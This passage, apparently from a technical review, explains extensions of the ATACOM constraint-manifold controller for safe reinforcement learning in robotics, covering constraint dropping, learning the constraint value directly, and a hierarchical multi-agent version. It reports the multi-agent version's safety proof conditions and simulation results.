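This cannot happen if every constraint limits a different control, as joint limits do for an arm with velocity control, or if the walls are perpendicular. Otherwise, the controller could repeat the sign test on the converted action and restore any constraint that the robot would now approach. Each repetition restores at least one constraint, so the procedure ends after a few repetitions.

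ATACOM-DC also depends more on the model than the original controller does. If the model has the wrong sign for a joint, ATACOM-DC drops the constraint that the arm is approaching. The original controller slows the arm in both directions, which limits the harm from such an error.

### Faster learning in simulation

The experiments used SAC with 15 seeds per method on modified versions of three earlier tasks. In the first, the seven-joint KUKA arm had to score in air hockey. In the second, the planar three-joint arm did the same with either velocity or acceleration control. In the third, a quadrotor had to follow a target along a figure of eight around a large cylinder.

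ATACOM-DC learned faster than the original ATACOM on every task and generally ended with better performance. The gain was largest for the seven-joint arm, which scored more often and hit the puck harder. Both methods had close to zero violations. ATACOM-DC had more in the first epochs, when the robot moved more freely, but later had about as many as ATACOM or fewer. Magliano and colleagues suggest that the robot learns to leave the risky area when the task does not require it to be there. On the seven-joint arm, the faster movements may also have caused small violations, because the model leaves out the motor torques and the controller that tracks the commands.

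Unconstrained SAC could not learn the seven-joint task. On the quadrotor task and on planar air hockey with acceleration control, it performed better than ATACOM-DC but still violated the constraints at the end of training.

The choice of slack function also matters less in the new version. A small β keeps the robot farther from danger, but in the original version it also slows the robot over a wider area whenever it moves away from danger. In tests with five seeds per value of β, ATACOM-DC kept its performance even when β was small.

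In D-ATACOM, which learns its constraint, dropping constraints sped up learning on planar air hockey with velocity control without making the arm less safe. With acceleration control, it had no clear effect, possibly because the sign test then depends on the learned constraint's gradient with respect to the joints' speeds, and that gradient may be inaccurate.

### Learning k directly

Magliano and colleagues also asked whether D-ATACOM needs the FVF, its estimate of future violations. One could instead train a network to predict k itself, along with its uncertainty. This is ordinary regression, and every measurement of k remains a valid target. But a target for the FVF includes the network's own estimate for the next state, so errors spread from state to state, and the correct value changes whenever the policy changes. If the robot measures k with its sign, it can also learn from safe states.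 For example, a reading of −0.3 at 30 cm from a wall is informative, while the FVF's cost is zero until the first violation.

They tested this on planar air hockey with velocity control. Replacing the FVF with a learned k gave similar performance but more violations. They then also held the threshold δ constant and removed the unconstrained warm-up phase. This version learned faster and more safely than all the others.

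The result is weaker evidence against the FVF than it seems, because only the first stage isolates the choice between k and the FVF, and in that stage the FVF was safer. Magliano and colleagues attribute the later improvement in safety mostly to the shorter unconstrained phase, and report no FVF version with the same two changes. The experiment does show that a directly learned k can converge quickly enough to make the warm-up unnecessary.

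The result also may not carry over to systems with momentum. An arm with velocity control can stop almost at once, so it is enough to know where the boundary is. With momentum, a crash can be unavoidable while k is still negative, as with the braking car, so even a perfect estimate of k would not be enough. Under acceleration control, J_k G is also zero for a limit on position, so the sign test gives zero for every action. If the network had learned a slight false dependence on speed, that error would determine whether the controller kept the constraint.

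A learned k alone would therefore be no safer than the hand-written constraint without long-term safety that failed in the air hockey test by Günster and colleagues. A designer could instead learn k and use the known robot model to build the speed-dependent constraint k* from it, but would need to know how hard the robot can brake. Magliano and colleagues recommend learning k directly only where long-term safety is not a concern.

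### A fixed safety controller for every agent

The second extension applies the manifold controller to teams of robots. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits control into two levels. At the upper level, a learned policy gives each agent a nearby target position every eight time steps. At the lower level, a simple rule proposes an action towards this target, and the original ATACOM formula converts that action into a safe one.

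Only the lower level enforces the constraints, and it has no learned parts. The upper level learns only to coordinate the team. It uses MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO in which the critic receives the whole team's state during training but each agent acts on its own observations. A graph neural network combines information about nearby agents and obstacles, so the same policy works for any number of them.

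*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) also has two levels, but its lower level learns to carry out skills safely with control barrier functions. As a lower level learns, the effect of a given upper-level instruction changes, much as the effect of an action does in D-ATACOM while the constraint changes. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the lower level fixed, but each agent still has to adapt to teammates whose upper-level policies are changing too.

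### When agents enter each other's constraints

Each agent has a constraint for every nearby agent or obstacle:

k = (r + m)² − D² ≤ 0.

D is the distance between the two, r is the distance at which they would collide, and m is a margin for braking. The margin is a small constant plus v²/(2b), where v is the speed at which they approach each other and b is the available deceleration. For two agents, b is twice the deceleration available to one, because both can brake. If two robots drive towards each other at 1 m/s each and can each brake at 1 m/s², then v is 2 m/s, b is 2 m/s², and the margin is the constant plus 1 m, which gives each robot the half metre it needs to stop.

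The margin is therefore large enough only if the other agent brakes too. If it kept driving at 1 m/s, the first robot would have to stop and then reverse to the same speed, which would require a margin of 2 m. The team's agents all run the same controller, but a person or a faulty robot might not brake.

The distance between two agents depends on how both move. Each agent treats the other's motion as part of the drift, as ATACOM does with the observed velocity of an obstacle. Suppose two robots with velocity control approach each other on a line, both with an action of 1 and A(μ) = μ, where μ is the gap that remains before the constraint is violated. At μ = 0.1, each compensates for the other and moves at 0.05, so the gap closes at 0.10, about as fast as if one robot were driving towards a fixed obstacle.

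### What the theorem covers

Guo and colleagues prove that if every agent starts on its own constraint manifold, all of them stay there and no pair violates its constraint. For each agent, the proof tracks the error k + μ, as in the original theorem. The other agents' motion appears only in the drift, which the compensation term cancels, so the error stays at zero. Every pair's constraint belongs to at least one agent, so all the pairwise constraints hold when each agent stays on its manifold.

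Besides the conditions of the original theorem, the proof requires that each agent controls only its own motion, that both agents in a pair have the same constraint, and that each agent observes the positions and velocities of all its neighbours.

These observations are not enough for robots with acceleration control. The braking margin depends on speed, so its rate of change depends on the neighbour's acceleration. In the example with a closing speed of 2 m/s, a neighbour that accelerates towards the robot at 1 m/s² increases the required margin by 1 m every second. The robot would have to know this acceleration when both robots are choosing theirs.

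The margin also causes a problem when the closing speed is zero, because the derivative of v² is then zero and an agent's acceleration has no immediate effect on k. If this happens at the boundary, it violates the original theorem's condition that the controls can influence every active constraint. The constant part of the margin leaves some room for the resulting errors, but the proof does not cover them.

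In the experiments, fewer than 2% of agents violated a constraint. Guo and colleagues name four causes:

- The controller acts in discrete time steps.
- Each agent considers only its nearest neighbours, three in these tests, and a new neighbour may already be too close when it enters the list.
- In a plane, an agent has two controls, so it cannot always satisfy three active constraints exactly.
- Agents estimate their neighbours' states with some error.

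### Tests with larger teams

Four of the six simulated tasks take place in a plane, and the other two use drones in three dimensions. In "spread", the agents cover a set of goals in any order, while in "target" each has its own goal. In "line", they form an evenly spaced line, and "bicycle" is like "target" but with vehicles that steer like a bicycle. The table compares the full method with two simpler versions. One is the rule of heading straight for the goal, and the other adds the manifold controller to this rule but has no learned upper level. An agent counts as safe if it has no violations in the whole episode, and as successful if it also reaches its goal.

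| Task | Safe: rule | Safe: rule and manifold | Safe: full method | Success: rule | Success: rule and manifold | Success: full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 32.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 32.2% | 49.2% | 87.3% |
| Target | 62.4% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 59.9% | 71.0% | 71.9% |
| Line | 33.3% | 96.9% | 99.7% | 33.1% | 48.2% | 85.8% |
| Bicycle | 61.0% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 59.2% | 54.7% | 64.7% |
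| Drone, linear model | 74.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 40.0% | 42.9% | 93.7% |
| Drone, Crazyflie model | 74.2% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 99.2% |

Most of the safety comes from the manifold controller. Without the upper level, agents often get stuck, and on the bicycle task the controller lowered the success rate. The upper level helped most on "spread", "line" and the linear drone task. On "target", it added only one percentage point, possibly because the agents there do not have to agree on who goes where.

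These rates are per agent, so with three agents, a rate of 98.6% means that up to about 4% of episodes could contain a violation.

Guo and colleagues also compared their method against reward penalties, Lagrange multipliers and *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025), which learns barrier functions. Their method had the best combination of safety and success, and it was the only one that was safe early in training. Much of this advantage comes from prior knowledge, because the designer supplies the agents' dynamics, the constraints and a rule for reaching a nearby target. The baselines did not include the earlier two-level method with barrier functions, which would have been a closer comparison.

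Guo and colleagues trained the policies with three agents and three obstacles, or six obstacles for the drones, then tested them with up to 21 agents or obstacles on a map of the same size. Nearly all agents remained safe without further training, while the baselines became much less safe. This is largely because the fixed controller applies the same formula to each agent's neighbours whatever the size of the team. Success rates also held up well on most tasks. However, a small failure rate per agent matters more in a large team. If 99% of agents in a team of 21 are safe, up to 21% of episodes could still contain a violation.

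The tests varied only the numbers of agents and obstacles. They did not include new dynamics, physical robots or agents that follow different rules.

The formula also saved far more computing time than in the single-quadrotor test by Liu and colleagues. Guo and colleagues estimate that a full training run on one GPU takes 9.4 hours with the formula, compared with 137 hours with a barrier-function filter that solves a quadratic program at every step.

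They consider the fixed lower level less suitable for tasks with physical contact, such as carrying an object together. In such tasks, the constraints would have to protect the object as well as the robots. The force on the object depends on several agents at once, but the proof requires each agent to control only its own motion.
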